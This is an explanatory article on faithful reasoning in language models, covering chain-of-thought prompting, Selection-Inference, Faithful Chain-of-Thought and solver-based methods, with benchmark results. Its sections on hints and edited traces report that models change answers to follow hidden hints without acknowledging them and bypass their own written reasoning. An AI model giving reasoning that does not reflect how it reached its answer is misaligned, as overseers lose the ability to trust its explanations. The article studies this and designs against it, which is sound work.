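# Faithful-by-construction reasoning: Selection-Inference and Faithful Chain-of-Thought

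## Why a written chain of thought may not explain the answer

Large language models tend to do better on questions that take several steps when they write out the steps before answering. The usual way of prompting a model does not guarantee that these steps show how it reached its answer, though readers naturally take them that way. In faithful-by-construction reasoning, the answer has to come from the stated steps, because the part of the system that produces it has nothing else to work from.

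The usual way to get a model to write out its reasoning is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few examples before a new question, and the model imitated their format. Each example had a question, intermediate steps (the chain of thought) and an answer. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples with bare answers, the model replied 27. After examples with intermediate steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and replied 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the technique raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 18% to 57% with no retraining.

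Wei and colleagues also suggested that the chain offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that a full account of the model's computations remained an open question. They had some evidence for the suggestion, because when the model wrote its steps after the answer instead of before, it was only about as accurate as with no steps at all. Writing the steps first therefore helped the model answer correctly on average, but that does not show whether the chain explains any particular answer.

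*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar et al., 2023) gives a GSM8K example in which the written chain of thought does not explain the model's answer. John has 13 lego sets and sells them at $15 each to pay for video games. He buys 8 games at $20 each and has $5 left. How many lego sets does he still have? He must have taken in $165 by selling 11 sets, so 2 remain. The model's chain multiplied 13 by $15 to get $195, multiplied 8 by $20 to get $160, and added the leftover $5 to the $195 to get $200. The model then answered 0, a number that appears nowhere in the chain and does not follow from any step. The 0 might come from the start of the question, which says John plans to sell all his toys, but nothing in the chain confirms this guess.

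Readers can at least see a mismatch like this. In another example from Lyu and colleagues, the model correctly writes that a hummingbird weighs much more than a pea, then answers "yes" although its reasoning supports "no". They point out that a chain with no visible inconsistency may be just as misleading, since nobody knows how the model actually reached its answer.

### Faithful, plausible, valid, correct

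A reasoning chain, in English or in code, is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the system produced the answer. It is *plausible* if it looks convincing to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for distinguishing the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They imagined a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought might be the worst case. They also concluded that human raters cannot measure faithfulness, because a person's opinion of an explanation reflects how convincing it is.

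Validity comes from logic. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, define it for a chain that starts from a context, meaning the facts and rules that come with a question. Each step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of statements and i is the one statement that the step derives from them. The chain is connected if every statement in every s either belongs to the context or is the i of an earlier step. It is *valid* if it is connected and each i follows logically from its s. The definition makes no reference to how the answer came about, so a model could write out a perfect proof next to an answer it had guessed, and the proof would still be valid. (Creswell and Shanahan themselves use "faithful" more strictly, for a system whose computations mirror logical validity. In Jacovi and Goldberg's sense a chain can be a faithful record of bad reasoning.)

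None of this makes the final answer *correct*, as John's lego sets show:

- **Faithful but wrong.** Someone types 13 − 8 into a pocket calculator and it displays 5. The subtraction is a completely accurate account of where the 5 came from.
- **Plausible but wrong.** Had the model written that John sold all his sets and so has none left, many readers would have accepted it, given how the question begins.
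- **Valid but wrong.** If the context mistakenly stated that John sold 12 of his 13 sets, it would follow that 1 remains.

A chain of thought can also reach the right answer by coincidence. Wei and colleagues found two such cases among 50 chains they read that had ended in the right answer.

### The shortcut from question to answer

The chain of thought and the answer can diverge because the model can draw on both the chain and the question when it writes its final line. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) shows this in a diagram with two routes to the answer A. One runs from the prompt P through the chain of thought C, and the other is a shortcut directly from P to A.

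They illustrate this with a prompt containing a misleading hint. The model changes its answer to match the hint, while the chain stays nearly the same and never mentions it. They also tested models on questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where adding a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

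Jia and colleagues derive three requirements from the diagram:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. Little uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who has read the chain.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. For someone who knows the chain, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C, so that altering the chain can alter the answer.

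If a model settles on an answer and then writes reasons to suit it, a reader may be able to predict the answer from those reasons even though they did not produce it.

For an ordinary model, these have to be estimated, and the estimates are unreliable. One of Jia and colleagues' own measures of necessity ranked the two models above in the wrong order. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) instead tests the models' internal activations. It replaces the activations at the chain-of-thought tokens with activations from a run that had no chain, then measures how far the probability of a reference answer falls, compared with the same operation at random other positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Phi-4-mini-reasoning averaged 0.082 across its layers, the ordinary phi-4, nearly four times as large, averaged 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B averaged 0.0000. Scores this low suggest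 that the models almost entirely bypass the chain, but they don't prove it, because a model may read the chain in its early layers and move what it needs to other positions, where this test no longer detects it.

A design is faithful by construction when it removes the arrow from P to A. If the answer is a fixed function of the chain, A = f(C), then C determines A, so H(A | C) and I(P; A | C) are both exactly zero and don't need to be measured. Editing the chain changes the answer whenever f gives a different value for the edited chain. If a language model computes the answer from C alone, its output may vary from run to run, so H(A | C) may be above zero. The chain is still complete, because the prompt can affect the answer only through C. These properties hold only if the arrow is really gone. Jacovi and Goldberg advised treating "inherent interpretability" as a claim until someone has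 tested it, and the same advice applies to faithfulness by construction.

### Editing the chain to see whether the answer follows

One can test whether the chain is necessary to the answer without looking inside the model, by editing the chain, keeping the question fixed, and checking whether the answer changes to match. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* reported an early version of this test, using added mistakes and paraphrases. The models' answers depended heavily on the chain in some tasks and very little in others. However, when the chain is free-form English, it is often unclear what answer an edited version should produce.

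In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which the answer is a fixed function of a structured chain. They tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model writes first | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A true-or-false checklist about a student's chemistry answer | The grade, which the checklist determines |
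| AVeriTeC | Yes-or-no answers to sub-questions about a claim | Whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim |
| TabFact | A query on a table | Whether a statement about the table is true |
| CRUXEval | A line-by-line trace of a short Python function | The function's output |

In one of their worked cases, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For the input 3, the model's trace records y = 4 and its answer is 8. The experimenters change the trace to y = 7, leave the function and input unchanged, present the altered trace as the start of the model's own reply, and ask only for the output. A model that works from the trace will answer 14. If it answers 8 again, it has not used the edited value. When the model's original trace is wrong, the experimenters replace it with the correct one and check whether the answer improves.

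The consistency score is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches what its own chain implies, before any edit. The strong score is the share in which the answer matches both before and after the edit. The difference between them is the share of cases in which the model looked consistent but then failed to follow the edit. This gap averaged about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four benchmarks. On AVeriTeC, the average consistency score was about 0.72 and the average strong score was about 0.49. The gap was smaller on TabFact, but the models' answers there agreed with their own queries in under a third of cases before any edit, so fewer cases could fail after it.

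Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-235B, the largest in the study, had a consistency score of 0.74 and a strong score of 0.16 on CRUXEval. On RiceChem, where the grade is hard to reach without adding up the checklist, its consistency score was 0.83 and its strong score was 0.70. This fits the diagram, because a model that is good enough at code can work out a function's output with little use of the written trace.

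Answering 8 is arguably right, since the function does return 8 and a sensible reader who spots a corrupted trace ignores it. Somov and colleagues tried telling the models that someone might have altered the chain and that it should take priority over the original question. The effect varied by model. With the most forceful wording, the strong score of Qwen-3 32B on AVeriTeC rose from 0.50 to 0.76, while that of Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01. Spotting the corruption therefore probably accounts for part of the gap in some models. But if a model can ignore any trace it disagrees with, agreement between trace and answer is weak evidence that the answer came from the trace.

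The models may also have tried to follow the edited chain and got the calculation wrong. To check this, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models write the checklist, query or trace as before, then pass it to a tool that computed the answer. The gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and benchmark. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B at 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B at 0.18, which apparently had trouble encoding the checklist in the tool call.

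Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation, although on CRUXEval they blame active bypass by the stronger Qwen models. The experiment cannot fully separate the two causes, because the tool removes both the calculation and the opportunity to answer from the question. The distinction hardly matters to someone designing a system, since the tool removes both problems. However, average accuracy across the models was lower with the tool on three of the four benchmarks. It fell from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact, from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, and rose slightly from 0.28 to 0.29 on RiceChem. Malformed tool calls may explain some of the loss. Another likely cause is that the tool removes the shortcut that lets a model answer correctly after writing a bad chain.

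These were all open-weight models, and the Qwen 3 models ran with their built-in reasoning mode off, so the numbers do not directly apply to models that reason at length before answering. Such models may well be more faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found post-hoc rationalisation rates in its test settings of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking on. None of these rates is zero, and the models are now old.

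Even a low rate of unfaithful reasoning does not guarantee that a given chain of thought explains its answer. A guarantee requires preventing the model from going straight from the question to the answer, which can be done in two ways. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) withholds the question from the step that draws conclusions. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought* (Lyu and colleagues) uses a solver for the last step, a deterministic program that computes the answer from what the model has written.

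## Selection-Inference: hiding the question from the step that draws conclusions

Selection-Inference splits each reasoning step into two calls to a language model. The selection call receives the context and the question, and picks a few statements from the context. The inference call receives only those statements and writes one new statement that follows from them. Because the inference call never receives the question, it cannot steer towards an answer.

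Creswell and colleagues repeat the two calls in a loop. If Cₜ is the context after t rounds and q is the question, each round goes as follows:

1. Selection picks a set of statements sₜ from Cₜ, given q.
2. Inference writes a new statement iₜ, given sₜ alone.
3. The new statement joins the context, so Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {iₜ}, and later rounds can select it.

The loop runs for a preset number of rounds, and the last inference is the answer. The same off-the-shelf model does both selection and inference, with a different prompt for each. Each prompt has its own worked examples, and those for inference leave out the question.

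At first, Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selection in its own words, but it often made up facts, so they had a program choose statements from the context instead. The program scores each statement by how likely the model would be to write it next, adding up the log-probabilities of the statement's tokens (words or pieces of words), given the prompt, the context, the question and anything already selected. It selects the statement with the highest total and repeats this until it has enough statements. Every selected statement is therefore an exact copy of one in the context.

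The program then joins the selected statements with "We know that", adds "Therefore," and passes the text to the inference call. The model continues the text, and the program keeps the first sentence.

### What colour is Greg?

One of the test tasks comes from bAbI, a collection of toy reasoning problems. The context lists some animals with their species and colours, but for Greg it gives only his species, lion. The question is what colour Greg is.

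In the first round, the selection call picks "brian is a lion" and "brian is white", and the inference call concludes that lions are white. In the second round, the selection call picks this new rule and "greg is a lion", and the inference call concludes that Greg is white. The first inference prompt does not mention Greg. A reader can also see that the answer rests on a single white lion. This does not prove that all lions are white, so the chain is not deductively valid, but the task calls for a reasonable guess from examples.

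In another chain for the same question, the first round concluded from a swan called Julius that swans are often gray, which is irrelevant to a question about a lion. The second round concluded from Brian that lions are often white, and the loop ended there. Creswell and colleagues present this as a recovery from an error, but no step applied the rule to Greg. The answer counted as correct because the scoring took the last word of the last inference, "white".

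In a third case, the system had to give the colour of a rhino, and the context had two white rhinos and a green one. The system selected the green one and answered "green". The chain shows where the answer came from, but not why the selection call picked that rhino.

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting produced an error that selection rules out. When asked about a frog called Julius, the model wrote "brian is a frog" and concluded that Julius was green like Brian. The context said that Brian was a rhino and that the only other frog was white. A selection call could not have picked "brian is a frog", because that statement was not in the context. An inference call can still write a false statement, and later rounds can build on it once it is added to the context.

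### How much of the gain came from the scoring

Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks. Five came from bAbI and five from ProofWriter, a set of artificial puzzles with facts such as "Charlie is quiet" and rules such as "All quiet things are cold". A ProofWriter question asks whether a statement is true or false, and its depth is the number of reasoning steps it needs. The average scores were:

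| Model | Answer only | Chain of thought | Selection-Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.94% | 41.32% | 58.75% |
| 280 billion parameters | 33.84% | 44.03% | – |

The small model with Selection-Inference beat a model 40 times its size. The models in this line of work date from 2023 or earlier, and current models reason far better, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

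The 2.94% is a misleading baseline because the model's output had to match the right answer exactly to count as correct. Under multiple-choice scoring, which takes the possible answer the model rates most likely, the same small model with no reasoning reached 57.31% in the paper's first version and 59.21% in the published one. The later figure is slightly above the 58.75% for Selection-Inference, although the text still describes it as significantly worse. Multiple choice is easier, and random guessing would get about 35% on this mix of tasks. But a jump from 3% to 59% with no change to the model suggests that much of the twentyfold gain came from getting answers into the expected form.

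The ProofWriter results support the same conclusion. The small model scored 0.34% when it answered directly and 15.73% with chain of thought, far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so most of its outputs probably did not match either permitted answer. Selection-Inference always gave a permitted answer, because the answer counted as "true" if one of its inferences matched the statement in question and "false" otherwise. A run that derived nothing useful would therefore still be right about half the time, if true and false statements were equally common. Selection-Inference averaged 57.93%.

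The experimenters also set the number of rounds to suit the problem. For example, a ProofWriter puzzle of depth 3 got three rounds. This gave the system information that would not be available in ordinary use.

The chains are more direct evidence. Two of the authors read the chains for 50 problems from each of the five bAbI tasks. On average, they judged 60% of Selection-Inference's selections valid, against 47% for chain of thought, and 56% of its inferences correct, against 38%, so over 40% of its inferences were still wrong.

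Creswell and colleagues thought selection was the main weakness, and the results of training the two calls separately on ProofWriter supported this. The inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection model trained for 40,000 steps and was still noticeably worse on deeper problems, where an early choice requires planning ahead. Together, the trained models raised the ProofWriter score to 78.95%.

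### Connected chains, and knowing when to stop

In August 2022, Creswell and Shanahan built a fuller system from trained 7-billion-parameter models. They define a reasoning chain as valid if it is connected and its inferences are correct, but the design guarantees only that it is connected. The selection model writes only the labels of statements, as in "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1", and a program replaces each label with its statement. In tests, at most about 1% of chains contained a made-up fact. Creswell and Shanahan attributed these to syntax errors in the selections, which they said a filter could catch.

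The design encourages correct inference but doesn't guarantee it. Without the question, the inference model can't tailor a conclusion to the answer, but it may still draw a nonsensical conclusion from two unrelated statements. Given a valid selection from ProofWriter, the trained model wrote the right conclusion at least 99.9% of the time. On EntailmentBankQA, a set of school science questions with supporting facts, an automatic comparison with the reference conclusions accepted 64% of the model's conclusions.

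Creswell and Shanahan also replaced the fixed number of rounds with a *halter*, a model that checks after each inference whether the system can answer yet. In one example, the question is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The context includes the facts that runways are a kind of pathway and that more pathways mean less congestion. After two rounds, the system infers that congestion falls as the number of runways increases. The halter first receives the question and this inference, and indicates that the system can answer. It then receives the inference and the list of choices, without the question, and picks more runways as the best match.

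The halter does not see the question at this last stage. If it did, it could answer from its own knowledge and ignore the chain. ProofWriter is an exception, where the halter receives the question because it has to compare the inference with the statement the question asks about. Every ProofWriter statement also appears in negated form, so answering from the question alone would be right only half the time.

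If the halter does not stop the reasoning within the permitted number of rounds, the system answers "Unknown". When Creswell and Shanahan excluded the questions the system answered this way, accuracy was nearly perfect on ProofWriter. On EntailmentBankQA, it was 87.5% when the context contained only relevant facts (Task 1) and 83.7% when it also contained distractors (Task 2).

The last addition is a beam search over possible chains. A *value function*, another trained model, estimates whether the latest step in a partial chain is correct, meaning that it is logically valid and lies on the shortest known proof. To get examples of bad steps, Creswell and Shanahan took good ones, swapped one of the selected statements for a random one, and had the inference model draw a conclusion. The search generates P candidate steps and keeps the B chains that the value function rates highest. It then generates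 P continuations of each and keeps the best B again, repeating until every chain has halted. The value function receives the question, but it can only choose between chains that the selection and inference models have already produced.

### Does the answer depend on the chain?

If the answer comes from reasoning over the context, the system should fail when the context is useless. Creswell and Shanahan tested this by giving it EntailmentBankQA questions with contexts from other, randomly chosen questions. Its accuracy was 9.4%, compared with 72.4% with the right context. A model that wrote a proof and an answer together, with access to the question throughout, got 30.0% with the random context and 64.6% with the right one.

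The gap between 9.4% and 30.0% is weaker evidence than it looks that the other model was answering from memory, because only the system could answer "Unknown". With four choices per question, as in the paper's examples, guessing alone would score about 25%. The system's 9.4% does show that it rarely produced a right answer without relevant facts, though this is partly because the halter declined to guess.

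In a related test on ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan kept the rules that a proof needed but removed all the facts, so no valid chain of reasoning could reach the answer. The model that wrote proof and answer together lost only 4.3 percentage points and still scored 61.2%, so it apparently relied on clues in the rules. Selection-Inference with the halter lost 48.8 points and scored 29.5%. It abstained from answering in 69.7% of cases.

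These last two figures imply that nearly all the answers it did give were right, which is odd because no valid chain could support them. Perhaps the selection model picked a rule whose conclusion answered the question, and the inference model produced that conclusion even though nothing in the context met the rule's condition. The answer would then come from a connected but invalid chain.

### What the separation costs

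The fairest way to measure what this design loses is to compare it with a baseline that Creswell and Shanahan call Proof Only + Halter. In this baseline, a single model writes the whole proof with the question in view, and a halter then produces the answer from that proof. The main difference from Selection-Inference is that selection and inference are not separate steps.

| Test | Proof Only + Halter | Selection-Inference + Halter | Proof Only + Halter, with search | Selection-Inference + Halter, with search |
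|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBankQA Task 1 | 78.5% | 72.4% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| EntailmentBankQA Task 2 | 60.3% | 55.9% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| ProofWriter, all depths | 79.9% | 78.3% | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 44.6% | 38.4% | 56.8% | 63.4% |

Without search, the separation lowered accuracy on every test, by as much as 6 points. Search eliminated the loss on Task 1 and turned it into a gain on ProofWriter, but a deficit of 3.3 points remained on Task 2. Search also requires many more calls to the models in every round.

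The Proof Only baseline got some of its accuracy by making up facts, which Selection-Inference forbids. With search on Task 2, it did so in 40% of problems, compared with 0% for Selection-Inference. Some of these facts may well have been true, since a language model can reproduce a good deal of school science, and a true fact missing from the context can still lead to the right answer. A user who wants answers based only on the supplied material would probably accept a 3-point loss in accuracy to avoid made-up facts.

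### Reasoning forwards without a map

Selection-Inference starts from the given statements and works towards an answer, which logicians call forward chaining. In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) argued that this is the wrong direction for long proofs. For example, to prove that Anne is white from seven facts about her and five rules, the system needs the facts that she is cold and round, and the rule that cold, round people are white. Other rules also end in "are white" but require her to be red or blue, which she may not be. The selection call picks one statement at a time, and if it picks the wrong rule first, it can't go back within that round.

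The choice also gets harder as the chain grows, because every inference adds a statement to the context. A context that starts with n statements has n + k − 1 by the k-th inference. Kazemi and colleagues ran the prompted version of Selection-Inference on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM and looked at five-step problems where a proof existed but the system failed to find it. Later inferences were less likely than earlier ones to belong to the proof, although they should have been closer to the goal.

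Many rounds repeated an earlier inference. On the five-step ProofWriter problems that the system wrongly labelled "Unknown", all five inferences were different in only 29% of cases. All five were identical in 7% of cases, and another 10% had only two distinct inferences.

LAMBADA works backwards from the statement to be proved. It looks for a rule that would establish the statement, turns the rule's conditions into smaller goals, and repeats until the facts settle each goal or no rule applies. On five-step problems, its relative accuracy gain over Selection-Inference was 56% on ProofWriter and 113% on PrOntoQA, another set of artificial logic puzzles. It also needed up to 11.8 times fewer model calls. The comparison did not include Creswell and Shanahan's trained value function, which addresses some of the same weaknesses, so it probably overstates LAMBADA's advantage over their fuller system.

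Working backwards requires the goal to be visible from the start, so LAMBADA does not hide the question, and relies on an ordinary program to combine the results of many small checks into a verdict. It also needs a definite statement to prove or disprove, such as "Greg is white", rather than an open question such as "What colour is Greg?"

Kazemi and colleagues did find support for dividing up the work. They checked PaLM's ordinary chains of thought on 50 five-step ProofWriter problems it had answered correctly, and only 28% of the chains were correct proofs. The most common fault was a made-up fact or rule, which often served as a shortcut to the right answer.

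### Questions without a supplied context

Selection-Inference needs someone to supply the relevant facts, and most questions come without them. *Factored decomposition* applies a looser form of the same idea to such questions. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model break each question into subquestions and answer each one in a fresh context that did not contain the original question. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model separately answers when each band formed. Over four sets of questions, average accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 86.0% for chain of thought and 79.7% for answering directly after a few examples. When the experimenters put mistakes into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% for chain of thought.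 When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 9.2 points instead of 21.3. The remaining drop is unsurprising, because the model receives the original question again, including the suggestion, when it combines the subanswers. It can also ignore the subanswers at that step, so the method makes the reasoning more faithful but not faithful by construction.

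## Faithful Chain-of-Thought: a program that a solver runs

Selection-Inference relies on a language model to draw each conclusion, but Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the method of Lyu and colleagues, uses an ordinary program instead. In the first stage, *translation*, a language model turns the question into a reasoning chain that alternates between English comments and code. In the second stage, a solver executes the code to produce the answer.

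One of their examples is a car park with 3 cars, where 2 more arrive, and the question is how many cars are there now. After six to ten worked examples in the prompt, the model writes a chain like this (slightly simplified):

```
# 1. How many cars are there at first? (independent, "3 cars")
cars_at_first = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive? (independent, "2 more cars")
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are there now? (depends on 1 and 2)
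answer = cars_at_first + cars_arriving
```

The comments split the question into subquestions and record which ones depend on others. They also give the support for each step, which can be a phrase from the question or outside knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. The Python interpreter ignores the comments, runs the three lines of code and outputs 5, so the model doesn't have to write the answer itself.

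The answer is guaranteed to be the output of executing the symbolic part of the chain. In the earlier notation, A = f(C), where C is the code and f is the solver. Changing the 3 to a 4 changes the answer to 6. A mismatch between chain and answer, as with John's lego sets, could not occur here.

The guarantee doesn't cover the English comments, which don't affect the output, or how the model arrived at the code. On one dataset, AQuA, it also doesn't cover the final step. AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra questions, so after the solver computes a number, the language model receives it with the question and picks the closest option. The model could ignore the number and answer from the question alone.

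### Other tasks, other languages

Lyu and colleagues changed the language and the solver to suit the task. CLUTRR is a set of short stories about families. In one, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model uses a notation the researchers made up for the task to write that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. A small inference engine then applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

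SayCan is a set of requests to a kitchen robot. If a user asks for something to eat that isn't sweet, the model writes a goal in PDDL, a language for planning problems. The goal is for the user to end up with a snack that isn't sweet. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. Unlike the car-park program, which spells out each step, this chain only describes the problem, and the planner works out the steps.

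StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The model writes that a pear has a density of about 0.6 g/cm³ and water 1 g/cm³, then puts both facts into Datalog, a logic programming language, with a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser than water. The solver, a Datalog engine, compares the two densities and returns no. It doesn't check them, so if the model had misremembered one, the solver would have used the wrong figure.

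### Accuracy with Codex

The main experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on ten datasets. These are the scores on seven of them, in per cent, first with a single chain (greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token) and then with majority voting, where the model writes 40 chains and the most common answer wins:

| Dataset | Chain of thought | Faithful Chain-of-Thought | Chain of thought, voting | Faithful Chain-of-Thought, voting |
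|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 63.3 | 72.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 42.1 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| SayCan (planning) | 86.4 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 94.2 |
| Date Understanding | 59.9 | 81.6 | 63.8 | 85.5 |
| Sports Understanding | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 48.5 | 58.9 | 45.7 | 71.9 |
| StrategyQA | 72.5 | 63.0 | 79.8 | 65.2 |

With a single chain, Faithful Chain-of-Thought beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of the ten datasets, though some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The gain on SayCan was three questions out of 103. On Date Understanding, a method that splits the question into subquestions but answers them in English scored 76.6%, so most of the 22-point gain may have come from the subquestions rather than the code. Voting over several chains cut the lead on GSM8K from 9 points to 2, perhaps because it removes many of the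 same arithmetic slips that a solver prevents, but it widened the lead on CLUTRR from 10 points to 26.

StrategyQA is the clear exception, with a score of 63.0%, slightly below the 63.9% that Codex reached with no reasoning. Lyu and colleagues inspected 70 questions that ordinary chain of thought had answered correctly and their method had not. They found that 29% of the errors were mistakes in Datalog syntax, which they attributed to Codex having seen little Datalog in training. Another 24% were endless loops of subquestions. For example, when asked whether potatoes are native to Europe, the model correctly answered that they come from the Andes, but then generated subquestions about the location of the Andes, the solar system and the multiverse until it ran out of space.

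They also suggest that writing Datalog made the English worse, since 17% of the errors were irrelevant subquestions. Many StrategyQA questions are hard because the model has to recall the right facts, which a solver can't help with. The yes/no format probably made the loss larger, because a program that fails to run gives no answer, while a model writing plain English can always guess.

### What the solver adds

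To find out which parts of the method mattered, Lyu and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | GSM8K | Date Understanding | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% | 81.6% | 58.9% |
| No English comments | 72.8% | 79.7% | 9.3% |
| No English comments except an opening instruction | 73.5% | 80.2% | 39.6% |
| No solver | 21.5% | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Without a solver, the model wrote the same kind of chain and then gave the answer itself. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3% to 21.5%, barely above the 19.6% it scored with no reasoning. This kind of chain needs a solver because the code names the quantities without computing them, so the model has to do all the arithmetic at once when it writes the answer. An ordinary chain of thought works out each intermediate number, as in "23 − 20 = 3", and later steps can use it. The 9-point lead over chain of thought is therefore a better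 estimate than this drop of what a solver adds to a model that reasons in English.

Removing the solver made almost no difference on SayCan. Each action in a plan corresponds closely to part of the goal, so the model can write the plan with little further work.

The English comments barely affected accuracy on GSM8K, where their main use is to let people who can't program follow the chain. On CLUTRR they were essential, apparently because they helped Codex work out what to write in a made-up notation for family relations that it could not have seen in training. Adding one opening line, an instruction to write a program answering the subquestions, raised the score from 9.3% to 39.6%.

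With GPT-4, the method scored 95.0% on GSM8K, 30 points above the 64.9% that Lyu and colleagues measured for chain of thought. But OpenAI had reported 92.0% for GPT-4, and the English subquestion method scored 91.8% in Lyu and colleagues' own tests, so their chain-of-thought baseline was probably too low and the real gain nearer 3 points. On AQuA, GPT-4 scored slightly higher with chain of thought (75.2%) than with Faithful Chain-of-Thought (73.6%).

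### The same idea with other aims

Two similar methods came out in November 2022, about two months before Faithful Chain-of-Thought. In *PAL* (Program-Aided Language Models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had Codex write a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. They wanted to improve accuracy, particularly by preventing arithmetic errors in correctly planned solutions. On GSM8K, their method scored 72.0%, compared with 65.6% for chain of thought.

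Gao and colleagues also made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell to 23.1%, while PAL still scored 61.2%. They compared 25 pairs of chains for the easy and hard versions of the same question, and in 16 of them the English reasoning was nearly identical. In most cases, then, the model still set up the right calculation but got the arithmetic wrong.

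Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, separated reasoning from computation in the same way. They point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, whereas a program can do them in a short loop. Their programs can also pass equations to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With Codex, the method raised the score on GSM8K from 63.1% to 71.6%, and on FinQA, which has questions about financial reports, from 40.4% to 64.5%. With GPT-4, it scored 97.2% on GSM8K, while chain of thought scored 92.0%.

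For Python tasks, Faithful Chain-of-Thought differs from these two methods mainly in its structured English comments. Lyu and colleagues approximated the other two by running their own method without the comments. The scores with and without comments were within 2 points of each other on six of the ten datasets. Removing the comments raised the score on AQuA and lowered it on StrategyQA, Sports Understanding and CLUTRR.

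*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to logic puzzles. It uses four logical languages, each with its own solver, for rule-based deduction, first-order logic (which adds "all" and "some"), constraint problems, and analytical puzzles from a law school admission test. The model translates the problem into one of these languages, and the solver finds the answer. If the solver reports an error, the model can revise its translation.

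With GPT-4 and no revisions, Logic-LM beat chain of thought on four of five datasets. It raised the score from 68.1% to 79.7% on ProofWriter and from 70.6% to 78.9% on FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems written by experts. On the fifth, PrOntoQA, the score fell from 98.8% to 83.2%. Every PrOntoQA translation ran without an error, so the wrong answers came from programs that were grammatical but wrong.

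Pan and colleagues call Logic-LM's reasoning faithful as long as the translation is correct, a stricter use of the word than Lyu and colleagues'. Even in the looser sense, Logic-LM is not always faithful, because it falls back on ordinary chain of thought when the translation won't run. On the law school puzzles, 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran before revision, so about two thirds of the system's answers there had no guarantee of faithfulness.

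### Do solvers still help newer models?

The early gains came from models that were bad at arithmetic and long deductions. Newer models are much better at both, so a solver helps less, but a bad translation can still introduce errors.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, which answers without the long private reasoning of later models. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o in a system that chooses a solver to suit each problem. The table gives the best scores each study reported for GPT-4o with and without a solver, except that the GSM8K score with a solver comes from a prompt without a worked example. Adding one raised that score, but it was still lower than the score with plain text.

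| Task | Plain text | With a solver | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) | 28.2% | 71.7% | He and Wang |
| ProofWriter | 60.3% | 94.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 74.4% | 95.6% | Xu and colleagues |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 78.0% | He and Wang |
| Matching patients to clinical trials | 78.0% | 82.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| PrOntoQA | 97.8% | 99.4% | Xu and colleagues |
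| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.7% | He and Wang |
| FOLIO | 76.0% | 69.1% | Xu and colleagues |
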